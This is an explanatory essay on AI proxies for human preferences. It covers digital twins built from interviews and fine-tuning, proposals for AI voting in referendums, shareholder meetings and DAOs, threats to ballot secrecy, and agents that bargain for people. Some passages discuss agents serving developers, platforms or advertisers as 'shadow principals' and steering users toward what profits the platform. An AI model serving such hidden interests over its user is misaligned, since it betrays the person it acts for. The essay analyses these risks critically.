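# AI proxies for human preferences: digital twins that vote, agents that act, and how far they match the people they stand for

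## What an AI proxy is and how one is built

An AI proxy is an AI system that votes, speaks or acts in place of one named person, called its principal. Lawyers, trustees and members of parliament have long acted for principals who cannot be present or do not have the time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made a cheap substitute for these human representatives conceivable. They learn from enormous quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive in a plausible way, and with enough material about one person they can produce plausible versions of that person's answers.

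The base model is the language model before anyone adds information about the principal. A digital twin is a model built from data about one person to predict what that person would say or choose. A proxy puts such predictions to use. A proxy with authority to take actions that have real effects, such as buying, negotiating or casting a vote, is a delegated agent. Fidelity is how closely a proxy's outputs match its principal's by a stated standard, of which there are several.

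### What a preference is, and how little of it anyone records

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as a person preferring X to Y. Records of preferences vary in how much they reveal. Suppose a city asks Irene, an invented voter, about three proposals: a night bus, a new swimming pool, and closing the old town to private cars. If she ticks the night bus over the pool, the city has a choice. If she puts all three in order (night bus, pool, closure), it has a ranking. Neither reveals how strong her preferences are. She might hardly care whether the bus or the pool wins, but dread the closure because she drives her mother, who cannot walk far, to a clinic in the old town. Scores of 10 for the bus, 9 for the pool and 0 for the closure would show that. Her ranking would not, because it would be the same if her scores were 10,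 2 and 1. Economists call information about order alone ordinal and information about strength cardinal.

A choice is also only evidence of a preference, since Irene may have misread the form or ticked a box to please a colleague, and there is usually little of this evidence. In 2022 Brazucracia, an online experiment in Brazil, showed volunteers two policies at a time and asked them to pick one. The policies came from a list of 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people, or about 33 each. Sixty-seven proposals make 2,211 pairs, so the average participant compared less than 2 per cent of them.

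Some missing comparisons can be inferred, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C presumably prefers A to C. But each answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so no scheme of questions can guarantee a complete order of 67 items in fewer than 315 answers. Thirty-three answers per person are enough for a collective ranking, whose reliability Gudiño-Rosero puts at about 95 per cent, but not for the individual rankings that a proxy needs.

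The problem is worse when issues interact. Suppose Irene would accept the closure if holders of a disabled badge could still drive in. Then a question about the closure alone has no right answer, and the city would have to ask about packages of decisions. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) studies votes like this, where each possible outcome is a combination of decisions on all the issues, so the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of issues. Ten yes-or-no issues give 1,024 packages, and twenty give more than a million. Nobody can rank a million packages, so the ranking has to come from a compact description of the voter. CP-nets are a formal way to write such descriptions, using conditional statements like "given an exemption, closure is preferred to no closure". A digital twin also tries to derive the voter's ranking from a description,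 but it relies on ordinary language and a lot of guesswork.

### Three ways to make a model answer as one person

The simplest method is to include a description of the person, called the persona, in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 US adults this way in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked for about two hours to an AI voice interviewer. It asked 99 scripted questions, starting with the person's life story, and about 82 follow-up questions that it generated during the interview. Each participant's answers averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then filled in long surveys.

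To predict a person's answers, the researchers' software assembles a single text. It starts with an instruction to answer as that respondent would, followed by the interview transcript, the survey answers, or both, in marked blocks. The researchers leave out any survey answer they want to predict. Up to four new questions follow, with their answer options and a template for the reply. The model, which is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the study's current version, returns one of the listed options for each question, word for word, or a number where the question calls for one. Only the text changes from person to person, because the model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same for everybody.

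For Irene, the input might be forty survey answers and a transcript in which she mentions the Thursday drives in passing. Nobody has asked her about the old town. The model receives the new question with four options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and answers "somewhat oppose". A persona with only her age, job and party might well have produced the opposite answer, since a left-leaning bus driver seems likely to support having fewer cars.

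Park and colleagues identify at least two processes behind predictions from interviews. One is retrieval, where the transcript already contains the answer under a different question. The other is inference, as when a participant mentions being enrolled in school and the model predicts that this person has no supervisor at work. By their count, the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. Predictions for the remaining half presumably rest on what similar people tend to think. A guess looks the same as a retrieved fact in the model's reply. Asking the model for a probability for each option, as the researchers did for 200 participants, is one way to reveal some of the uncertainty.

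Thinner personas are common. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a description drawn from attributes such as gender, age, party, religion and income, plus any earlier answers from the person. The prompt forbids hedging and generalities. That instruction deserves some suspicion because it makes the output sound like an individual even if the persona contains too little to distinguish one.

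Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs on a set of examples come closer to the recorded ones. Gudiño-Rosero turned each Brazilian choice into an example with a line about the participant (age, sex, education, place, political leaning), the two proposals, and the one the participant picked. He included every example twice, with the proposals in opposite order, because language models tend to favour an option for its position in the text. To save computation, he used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains only a fraction of the network's parameters, here about 12 per cent, and freezes the rest.

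Gudiño-Rosero trained one shared model on half of the participants, rather than a separate model for each person, and tested it on the other half. If Irene had been in the test half, the model would have received only her demographic line, and it would have made the same predictions for another woman with the same line. He calls these personalised digital twins, but they seem closer to twins of a demographic type.

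Fine-tuning can be combined with a richer persona. Park and colleagues fitted an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to the target questions by training it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to those questions. They then gave it information about the new person by putting that person's interview and surveys in the prompt. When they trained the same model on demographics alone, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

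A twin made by either method reflects the person at the time the data was collected. The third method keeps a memory file that the system continues to update. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name that uses this method. A language model interviews the user and writes the information it selects into a free-text document. When a new topic comes up, the software uses that document to generate a short opinion in the user's name, with or without a further interview on the topic. The user can open and edit the file, and any edit affects all later contributions on every topic.

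Irene's file might contain the line "Drives her mother to the old-town clinic on Thursdays; against car bans without exemptions". This time the proxy produces a paragraph supporting the closure on condition that badge holders can still drive in, a position that a list of four options could not have captured. If her mother changes clinics, somebody has to update the line, or the proxy will continue to rely on a Thursday drive that Irene no longer makes.

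A memory file is still a persona in a prompt, but now software selects and condenses what goes into it. Condensing in itself seems to reduce accuracy very little. When Park and colleagues replaced full transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy on survey questions fell by less than a percentage point. But those summaries came from two-hour interviews on a script that outside researchers had designed for breadth. A short chat gives the interviewer much more influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a 2026 post by two of Habermolt's builders, describes a parent who leans towards a social media ban for under-15s after a question about children's mental health, but against it after a question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The file could record whichever leaning the interviewer's question prompted as the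 parent's settled view.

### Simulation, mediation and representation

The same twin can serve very different purposes that are easy to confuse. The twins that Park and colleagues built are simulations that researchers use to predict people's responses. The participants agreed to academic use of models that imitate them, and a twin's answers don't commit anyone to anything. Political campaigns have a similar use in mind. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviews Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who distinguishes a persona that a chatbot invents, a synthetic population that matches an electorate statistically, and a digital twin of a real individual. He thinks a synthetic population usually serves a party best. This makes sense because a campaign loses little by being wrong about Irene if it is right about the electorate as a whole, but a synthetic population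 would not work as a proxy for Irene herself.

A mediator helps people who are present to agree. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. It takes the written opinions of a group and drafts statements that the members might all accept, to which they then respond. The people speak for themselves throughout, but Low and colleagues point out that they must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves, so the number who can take part depends on how much attention people can give.

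A proxy stands in for someone who is absent. In Habermolt, a working example, the software could submit an opinion in Irene's name while she drives the night bus, and she could correct it the next morning. Low and colleagues treat this ability to correct the proxy as part of what separates their platform from simulation. I would probably treat it as a requirement for a good proxy rather than part of the definition, because a system that cast Irene's vote and gave her no way to object would still be a proxy, though a bad one.

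### One person or many, one system or many

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, has mostly concerned one system serving one person. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda about the risk of human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) also consider cases with more people or more systems. They treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation and label each case with the number of people, then the number of systems.

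- Single/single delegation is one person and one system, such as Irene and her proxy.
- Single/multi is one person and several systems. Irene might have one that votes and another that haggles over her electricity contract.
- Multi/single is several people and one system, for instance a group using the Habermas Machine.
- Multi/multi is several people and several systems, which is what a city gets when every resident has a proxy.

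A "person" here can also be an institution, if it is organised enough to act as one. Simulation fits the scheme awkwardly, because the researcher or campaign does the delegating, not the people the twins imitate.

Critch and Krueger argue that releasing several AI systems, each meant for a different person, immediately creates a multi/multi situation, so giving everyone a proxy cannot remain a set of separate single/single problems. They expect that developers will not have accounted for how the systems and their users affect one another. They compare this to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. They leave open whether ordinary institutions could cope with the equivalent for powerful AI, and recommend working on the problem beforehand. A consultation about an old town has the same structure, though the stakes are far lower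 than human extinction.

The alternative is a single system aligned with everybody. A city-wide assistant, for example, would have to serve both Irene, who dreads the closure, and a neighbour with asthma who longs for it, so its builders would have to decide how much each of them counts. Critch and Krueger mention one approach, which is to weight the stakeholders' reward functions, numerical measures of how good each outcome is for each person. They also concede that it is much less clear what "aligned" means with many stakeholders than with one. With separate proxies, the builders don't have to make that decision within the system. Irene's proxy can oppose the closure outright while her neighbour's supports it, and anyone can check each proxy against the person it stands for. Gudiño-Rosero notes that a twin of a whole political party can't be checked in the same way. The conflict is then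 resolved by a voting rule that residents can read and argue about.

Someone still has to choose that rule, and the dispute over weights can start again there. It also isn't always clear how many systems there are. Critch and Krueger allow that a set of interacting systems may sometimes be better viewed as one composite system. It is easy to see proxies this way, because ten thousand of them running on one company's base model differ in almost nothing except what they know about their principals. Where a proxy knows little about its principal, it falls back on the base model's defaults, which are much the same for everyone. Low and Duys warn in the Cooperative AI Foundation post that if people never come back to revise what their agents did, those agents end up reflecting the firm that built the model.

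## Proposals for digital twins that vote

In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist then at the MIT Media Lab, proposed giving every citizen a software representative, trained on that citizen's data, that would read and vote on every bill. The idea is now called augmented democracy. The economists Hans Gersbach of ETH Zurich and César Martinelli have adapted the idea for Swiss referendums, as described in Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond*. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sketch a looser design in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*.

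Two other proposals concern private organisations. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that proxies vote on behalf of people who own shares through mutual funds. In a February 2026 post on X, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using them in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online groups whose members vote with digital tokens on matters such as how to spend common funds. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) summarises his plan.

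| Proposal | What the proxy learns from | Does its vote bind? | When the person steps in | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidalgo | Reading habits, social media, psychological tests | Not in early trials; later, yes | As often as the person likes, from always to never | An open market of competing algorithms |
| Gersbach and Martinelli | The citizen's political views and ethical values, over time | No | In a second round of every referendum | Electoral authorities coordinate and monitor it |
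| Schneier and Sanders | Voting history and past conversations with the AI | Only if the voter authorises it | When the proxy is unsure, or the issue matters most to the person | An open question |
| Fulay and colleagues | Background questions, policy preferences, open-ended answers | It determines or informs how the fund votes | Before a meeting, or afterwards to correct the proxy | Presumably the fund |
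| Buterin | Past messages and stated values | Yes | When the agent flags a key issue | Each member has a personal model |

### Two bottlenecks

Hidalgo thinks direct democracy fails because citizens lack the "cognitive bandwidth" to study every decision. By his count, the 114th US Congress considered more than 9,000 bills in two years, or about 87 a week. In his view, newspapers and social media don't help, because they add communication for people who already have too much of it. He also rejects liquid democracy, in which people pass their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. A few people at the ends of these chains would decide for everyone else, much as politicians do now.

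The number of bills is a good argument against asking everyone to vote on everything. Hidalgo's turnout figures are weaker evidence that people lack the attention to do so. He cites a median of 67 per cent in presidential elections around the world, 42 per cent in European Parliament elections, and 24 per cent in a New York mayoral election. But choosing a mayor is one decision every four years, and someone who skips it hasn't necessarily run out of attention. Hidalgo also says that people are tired of politicians, which is a different problem. A proxy might also have little to learn from someone who has stopped following politics.

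*AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (Schneier, 2023) attributes the problem to the ballot, which reduces a voter's detailed views on many issues to a choice between perhaps two to five candidates or parties. In information theory, a "lossy" channel loses some of what passes through it. A proxy that answers yes or no to 87 bills a week would save the voter attention, but each answer would still omit how much the voter cares and which amendment would change their mind. Fixing this requires a different ballot as well as a proxy. Schneier and Sanders suggest ballots with hundreds of items and, more speculatively, continuous polling of proxies with an elaborate menu of options. A popular but slightly misworded idea would then not have to wait years for another vote.

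Proxies still require some attention, because people have to train and check them. If Irene, the invented bus driver, checked one in twenty of her proxy's votes on those 87 bills, she would have to read about four bills a week. The shareholder proposal faces a similar difficulty. When the asset manager Vanguard ran a pilot that let small investors choose from a menu of voting policies, only 2 per cent of those eligible opted in. Fulay and colleagues see such low participation as a reason to automate the work, and a menu of ready-made policies may indeed be unattractive. But they also expect long interviews to produce more accurate proxies, and investors who won't pick from a menu seem unlikely to sit through an interview. Proxies for the other 98 per cent might have to rely on very little information.

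Buterin would also use software to reduce the number of proposals. According to Rodrigues, Buterin suggests prediction markets in which agents bet on whether members will accept a proposal and are paid if they bet correctly. This should discourage spam. However, it rewards agents for predicting what will pass, so a good but unfamiliar proposal could do badly.

### Advisory and binding votes

In Gersbach and Martinelli's proposed referendum, the twins vote first. The authorities publish the result and people discuss it. Citizens then cast their own digital votes and can change the choices their twins made. Martinelli told Swissinfo that the first round is the "counterpart of an informed survey". He thinks it would help most with local questions, which the media increasingly neglect. People would still make the final decision, and could take into account emotions or facts that their twins had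 missed.

A published first round doesn't require twins, though. In Assessment Voting, another of Gersbach's proposals, a random but representative group of citizens votes first. That would give the public a similar signal without a model of each citizen's politics. The extra benefit of twins must therefore be to the individual voter. Irene would see how a model of her had voted and could use that as a starting point. If the twin got her views wrong, the mistake would do her little harm, provided she checked how it had voted.

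If a voter doesn't check her twin's vote, the outcome depends on an easily overlooked rule about whether that vote lapses or stands. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and in the first round their twins support a measure by 6,000 to 4,000. In the second round 4,000 people vote, and they reject it by 2,400 to 1,600. If the twins' votes lapse unless people confirm them, the measure fails. If the votes stand unless people change them, and the twins of the 6,000 people who stayed at home had split 3,600 to 2,400 in favour, the measure passes by 5,200 to 4,800. Under the second rule, the twins' votes are binding for everyone who does nothing, whatever the first round is officially called.

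Swissinfo describes citizens casting their own votes but also adjusting a preliminary choice, which could fit either rule. The NOMIS Foundation's description of Gersbach's current research project, *Trustworthy AI Voting Assistants and Supported Democracy*, suggests the first. It describes "voting twice" as a non-binding AI recommendation followed by the citizens' definitive vote.

Even an advisory result can influence the final vote. Some people may follow the apparent majority, and others may not vote because the outcome looks settled. Opinion polls raise the same concern, but this poll would carry the authority of the electoral office. An error shared by many twins would also affect the published figure before any citizen had voted.

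The main argument for letting digital twins cast binding votes is that advice saves people less attention. Irene still has to decide after getting advice, which is reasonable for four referendums a year but not for thousands of DAO proposals. Buterin therefore wants agents to handle routine votes and refer only key issues to people. Hidalgo would let each person choose a setting anywhere between autopilot and approving every vote. Schneier and Sanders start with an adviser and treat authorising it to vote as a much more speculative step. Beyond that, they imagine a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote. They suggest that a proxy practise by guessing its principal's answer to a real or simulated question, then checking the guess. The results would show how often the proxy needs to ask and how far the person should trust it.

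Binding proxies also give people who draft proposals a reason to tailor them to the proxies. Hidalgo suggests that algorithms could eventually write laws designed to win a given level of approval. A drafter with access to the proxies could test thousands of wordings on them overnight, which no one could do with human voters. Some winning wordings might appeal to citizens while others exploit quirks in the models, and the approval figure alone would not distinguish them.

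A shareholder's proxy informs the fund, which casts the final vote. Fulay and colleagues weight each investor *i* by *vᵢ*, that person's share of the money in the fund. The proxy estimates *πᵢ*, the probability that the investor would support a proposal. Estimated support is the sum of *vᵢ* × *πᵢ* over all investors. Fulay and colleagues also allow each probability to be rounded to a yes or no before the addition.

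That choice can reverse the result. Suppose Ana owns 50 per cent of a fund, Ben 30 per cent and Cleo 20 per cent, and their proxies put their probabilities of supporting a proposal at 0.55, 0.10 and 0.60. The weighted sum is 0.275 + 0.03 + 0.12, or 42.5 per cent support. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 first raises support to 70 per cent, because Ana and Cleo then count as full supporters. A fund that votes all its shares with the majority would vote against the proposal in the first case and for it in the second. Splitting the fund's shares in proportion to support would reduce the difference but not remove it.

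### A copy or a hired expert

Most of these designs aim for a copy that votes as the person would have voted. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes something closer to a hired delegate. A lawyer, for example, is useful because they know more law than the client and don't reproduce the client's misunderstandings.

Suppose the proposal to close the old town to cars has an annex that exempts holders of a disabled badge. Irene hasn't read it and would vote no, because she drives her mother to a clinic there. A good copy would also vote no, while a good expert would take both the annex and the clinic trips into account and vote yes. If Irene would agree after reading the annex, the expert has served her better, but it is hard to say whether such informed preferences should count as hers.

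The copy is much easier to check, because any vote that differs from how Irene says she would have voted is a mistake. When the expert's vote differs from hers, it may be a mistake or it may be based on the annex, and to find out she has to read the annex herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. The expert's freedom to depart from her opinion also leaves more room for the opinions built into the base model. The copy has the same weakness where it lacks data about her and has to guess.

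But an expert may need less personal data. Irene could write it a short brief, such as "protect access to the clinic and keep fares low", instead of handing over her reading habits and social media accounts. She could give the same brief to two competing agents and compare their advice. An expert is also the only option for some of the groups that Schneier and Sanders want proxies to represent, including animals and future generations. These groups can't train or correct a copy, so somebody else would have to write the brief.

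Several proposals combine the two approaches. Fulay and colleagues start with proxies that predict how an investor would vote now, but hope that later ones will predict how the investor would vote with more time and knowledge. They contrast their proxies, which follow individual investors, with "investor assemblies" of about 150 randomly chosen shareholders, who would discuss the issues and use their own judgement. A proxy that begins to predict better-informed votes moves some way towards the second approach. This change would be hard to notice, since a vote looks the same whether it reflects the investor's opinion or an improvement on it. Fulay and colleagues suggest showing people the better-informed votes and asking whether they accept them, which would at least make the change visible.

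Gersbach and Martinelli's twins copy their voters' values but are partly experts on the facts. Martinelli says a twin would use the same sources its human counterpart would consult, so it would resemble Irene with more time to read. Those sources may contain propaganda, so he suggests training the AI to detect misleading content, but then somebody has to decide what counts as misleading. In a system that electoral authorities coordinate, the state, or whoever trains the model for it, would have some influence over which claims every twin accepts about a referendum.

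### Bribery, coercion and the secret ballot

A secret ballot prevents other people from seeing how someone voted, and it also prevents voters from proving how they voted. Vote buyers therefore have little reason to pay, and landlords have little reason to threaten their tenants, because they can't check how anyone voted.

People need to see what their proxies do in order to correct them, but this conflicts with ballot secrecy. Hidalgo wants people to be able to audit their avatars, and Fulay and colleagues want investors to be notified of each vote and the reasons for it. In a public election, such a notification would be proof of how someone voted. Irene could use it to sell her vote, or her landlord could demand to see it.

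The text that instructs the proxy is even more valuable to a vote buyer than a receipt. If the landlord can make Irene add "agrees with the property owners' association on housing" to her proxy's memory file, he gets her vote on every future housing question for the price of one. With a copy of the whole file, he could run his own twin of her and predict her vote without seeing her ballot. Gersbach and Martinelli's design could give the authorities similar predictions for every citizen, and Swissinfo acknowledges that people may find government access to such models unsettling.

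Votes on many blockchains are public by default. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* quotes Buterin's warning that without privacy "governance becomes a social game". One of the two main protections in his February plan, as Rodrigues reports it, is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A member could use it to prove she is entitled to vote without revealing who she is or how she voted.

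The other protection is a secure environment for the agent's work. In multi-party computation, several computers process data together without any of them having access to all of it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that is supposed to keep even the machine's owner out. Civic AI's *AI with us* describes how a "shadow" model of a person might be placed in a sealed box, where it receives confidential information from others and outputs a single decision. Members of a DAO could then vote on a job application or a legal dispute without reading the private documents.

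Hiding a vote doesn't by itself stop the voter from revealing it for money. Buterin's earlier work on MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) addresses that problem. A voter submits an encrypted vote, but can secretly change the key that makes her votes valid. If Irene votes in front of her landlord, he can't tell whether she had already changed her key, in which case the vote he saw won't count. A coordinator decrypts the votes and publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct. The coordinator can't falsify the total undetected, but can read the votes, so a corrupt coordinator could tell the landlord whether the vote he saw counted.

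Newer work tries to remove the need to trust this coordinator. AMBCrypto's *Vitalik highlights new infrastructure for private onchain voting and auctions* reports that Buterin endorsed Interfold, a system meant to keep votes private while letting anyone verify the result. He also hopes for progress in obfuscation, which turns a program into a version that still works but hides its inner workings. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* explains that combining obfuscation with a blockchain could support collusion-resistant voting without a trusted committee. Researchers are still pursuing the formal version, indistinguishability obfuscation, which would make it impossible to tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that do the same thing. MACI's code repository was archived on 19 August 2026, according to *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic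 tally for token weighted voting*, though that doesn't mean the method has failed.

All these methods protect the vote after the proxy has decided how to cast it, but they do much less to protect the proxy's instructions. A landlord who stands beside Irene while she edits her file can still dictate it, and if he keeps her phone and her keys, she can't undo the change. She would need a way to show him one file while the proxy secretly followed another. Cryptography also can't stop someone from building a twin of her from public posts, and a secret ballot will conceal less as such twins become more accurate.

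Strong secrecy also makes it harder for Irene to hold her proxy to account. If she can't prove to her landlord how it voted, she may not be able to check reliably herself. Simulated questions like those Schneier and Sanders suggest would partly solve this by letting her see how the proxy responds without producing a receipt for a real vote. Her landlord could demand to watch the simulation, but he would learn only how the proxy was likely to vote. Outsiders would still struggle to detect whether a company had tilted its proxies in its own favour, since they would see the totals but not which proxies had voted against their principals' wishes. Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible", which seems much too strong for software that somebody else trains and operates.

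### Use by October 2026

Most documented work on these designs consists of proposals, research and non-binding trials. Hidalgo recommended starting with non-binding votes in universities, libraries and non-profits, and expanding from a hundred participants to a hundred thousand as trust grew. In the Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero used, neither the volunteers' choices nor the model's predictions were binding.

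Gersbach's project runs from 2026 to 2031. The NOMIS Foundation says his team will first model trust and bias, then build a prototype and test it in controlled experiments, with pilots around Swiss referendums where possible. The prototype, a "digital personal voting advisor", will explain proposals and compare them with the user's preferences, which is more modest than voting on the user's behalf.

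Fulay and colleagues want researchers to first study what shareholders prefer and why, for instance through voting records and interviews. They also suggest testing proxies' predictions against investors' votes on existing shareholder proposals, and call for pilots with asset managers. In 2023, Schneier called the political version "still science fiction" and saw no clear path to it from representative democracy. In their 2025 excerpt, he and Sanders still considered most of their scenarios too distant to predict clearly.

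A binding vote by a proxy is most plausible in a DAO. DAO voting software generally checks whether a vote carries a valid cryptographic signature, and a program with access to a member's key can produce one. A member could therefore let an agent cast binding votes without asking the organisation, and the other members might never find out. *Agentic governance*, product documentation from the company Event Horizon, already lists features of its governance agents, although the product's existence doesn't establish that the agents cast binding votes.

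## Agents that bargain and act on a person's behalf

A digital twin needs only information about Irene to predict her answer to a survey, but a delegated agent also needs authority, because other people have to accept that she is bound by what it signs or pays. To renew her electricity contract, for example, the agent needs access to her account and bank card, and it may have to deal with a supplier's agent designed to make her pay more. Her vote on the old town will rarely decide the result, but her agent's choice of tariff is enough to bind her to a contract at once, even if that tariff is wrong for her.

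### The principal-agent problem

Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts for someone else, called the principal. The principal-agent problem arises when their interests differ and the principal can't fully observe what the agent knows or does. A standard example is an estate agent on a 2 per cent commission. If another month of viewings would add 10,000 euros to the price of a house, the owner would gain 9,800 and the agent 200, which may not be worth a month's work. The agent has a reason to recommend the first decent offer, and the owner can't easily tell whether that is good advice. The usual remedies are closer monitoring and contracts that tie the agent's pay more tightly to the result.

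Software doesn't get tired of viewings or work for commission, so most of the theory of how to pay agents doesn't apply to it. But as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI agents, the classic problem assumes that the agent already knows the principal's preferences. A software agent has to be given them first, and this can fail because the principal can't state them fully or because the agent misreads what she states. Someone selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, safety and dozens of other things. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect the complexity of people's preferences to be a good predictor of where they will use agents.

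Hidden information is almost the same problem with an AI agent as with a human one. Irene can't observe how many tariffs her agent compared, or why it rejected one. Conflicts of interest also remain, but they now lie mainly with the firms behind the agent. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals", because the agent may serve their objectives alongside the user's.

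Their influence depends partly on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The borrowed agent works better with the platform's own data, but it may steer Irene towards whatever earns the platform most. She can avoid this by bringing her own agent, but some platforms may not let it in. Her own agent may also be free because advertisers pay for it, as they do for web search.

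### What a wrong valuation costs

Suppose Irene wants to buy a second-hand wheelchair for her mother. It is worth 100 euros to her, and the seller would accept as little as 60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the 40-euro difference is the surplus they can share. Each side's agent names a figure. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, the price is halfway between them. If the seller's agent names 60 and Irene's names *v*, she pays (60 + *v*) / 2, and her gain is 100 minus that price.

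| Value named by Irene's agent | Price | Irene's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 120 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 150 | 105 | −5 | 45 |

Each euro by which the agent overestimates the wheelchair's value to Irene costs her 50 cents. If it names more than 140 euros, she would be better off without the wheelchair. If it names 80, she pays 70 and profits from its mistake. But if it names 55, there is no deal and the whole surplus of 40 is lost, including the 20 that an accurate agent would have won for her. She might never find out that a deal was possible, because a failed negotiation looks much the same either way.

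So an agent bargaining for Irene needs more than an accurate model of her preferences, because part of its job is to conceal them. If it knows she would pay 100 and can guess the seller's limit, it should name a lower figure, and the seller's agent has the same reason to name one above the seller's limit. If her agent names 75 and the other names 85, they make no deal, although an honest exchange would have left both principals better off. The seller's side also has a reason to make her agent overestimate what she would pay, because every euro she loses through an inflated price goes to the seller, whereas nobody profits so directly when a digital twin gets a survey answer wrong.

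### Settling conflicts by negotiation

Some people hope that agents could bargain over traffic, noise and building plans. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, builds on an idea of the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal, and regulation would be unnecessary. Such deals usually fail because of transaction costs, the effort of finding the people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Krier thinks AI agents could make these costs very small. A programme thesis by Obadia (2026) for ARIA, a British research funding agency, also describes AI as "collapsing" them.

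The argument starts from the premise that officials don't know enough to make good rules. A ban on cars in the old town treats Irene's trip to the clinic the same as a stranger's short cut. Krier describes a similar scheme in London that annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. He would let taxis in for a fee that agents set by continuous bargaining, and let emergency journeys through free. A neighbour with asthma could have an agent that asked diesel lorries for a high price and Irene for a low one. This would be more precise than a ban, but exempting disabled badge holders would also solve most of Irene's problem without any agents.

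The next premise is that transaction costs stop people from making such deals, and that agents would remove those costs. Software might find prices, negotiate and check compliance cheaply. But some transaction costs are useful, as Shahidi and colleagues illustrate with job applications. The effort of writing one used to discourage people with little interest in the job. Now that AI can write a tailored letter in seconds, employers receive far more applications and have to spend more on sorting them. The same could happen with bargaining if every resident's agent could open a thousand negotiations in a morning.

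Agents must also know in detail what their principals want. Krier imagines one that knows a person will tolerate loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, and would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the journey. He accepts that the agent's model of the person will never be perfect. In his scheme, though, its errors would result in many small payments that nobody had time to check.

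People must also refrain from holding out for more. If a developer needs the consent of a hundred homeowners, the last one can demand a very high price. Krier suggests that the owners form a club in which each privately enters a minimum price, and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same price for everyone. He argues that honesty is then the best policy, but that seems doubtful. Suppose three owners have minimums of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 euros. The lowest common price they would all accept is 30,000, or 90,000 in total. If the third owner claims 40,000 and the developer is willing to pay 120,000, the deal still goes through and every owner gets another 10,000. Krier's second safeguard, a recurring tax on the price an owner claims, would discourage such lies, but it would also charge the most to people who love their homes.

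Finally, somebody has to decide who owns what at the start and enforce the agreements. Krier leaves both jobs to the state and the courts, along with preventing catastrophes such as man-made pandemics, which he thinks nobody should put a price on. He says it is a constitutional choice whether residents start with a right to quiet or their neighbours start with a right to make noise.

That choice matters because bargaining rewards those who start with more. Suppose a delivery firm saves 5 euros by using a street where two households each have a child with equally bad asthma. The rich household would pay up to 20 euros to keep the lorry out, while the poor one can afford only 3. If the firm has the right to drive through, the rich household can pay it to stay away and the poor one can't. If residents have the right to clean air, the poor household can refuse the firm's 5 euros, but it may accept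 because it needs the money. Krier makes the same point with a poor farmer who sells pollution rights to a factory for quick cash.

Krier answers parts of the objection. Agents could organise 10,000 residents against a factory almost instantly, which would help people who are numerous but scattered. Public vouchers could give everyone a basic agent to negotiate for them, but the poor household would still be 2 euros short. Krier also wants some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, to go to a vote in which everyone counts equally. That would answer the objection for those questions, but somebody must first choose them, and people with money would have a strong interest in that choice.

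### Experiments with agents that trade

People with equal money may still have unequal agents. Krier expects the difference to be small, because a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues agree that software is cheap to copy, but add that if more computing power improves an agent's performance, its price could rise with the stakes.

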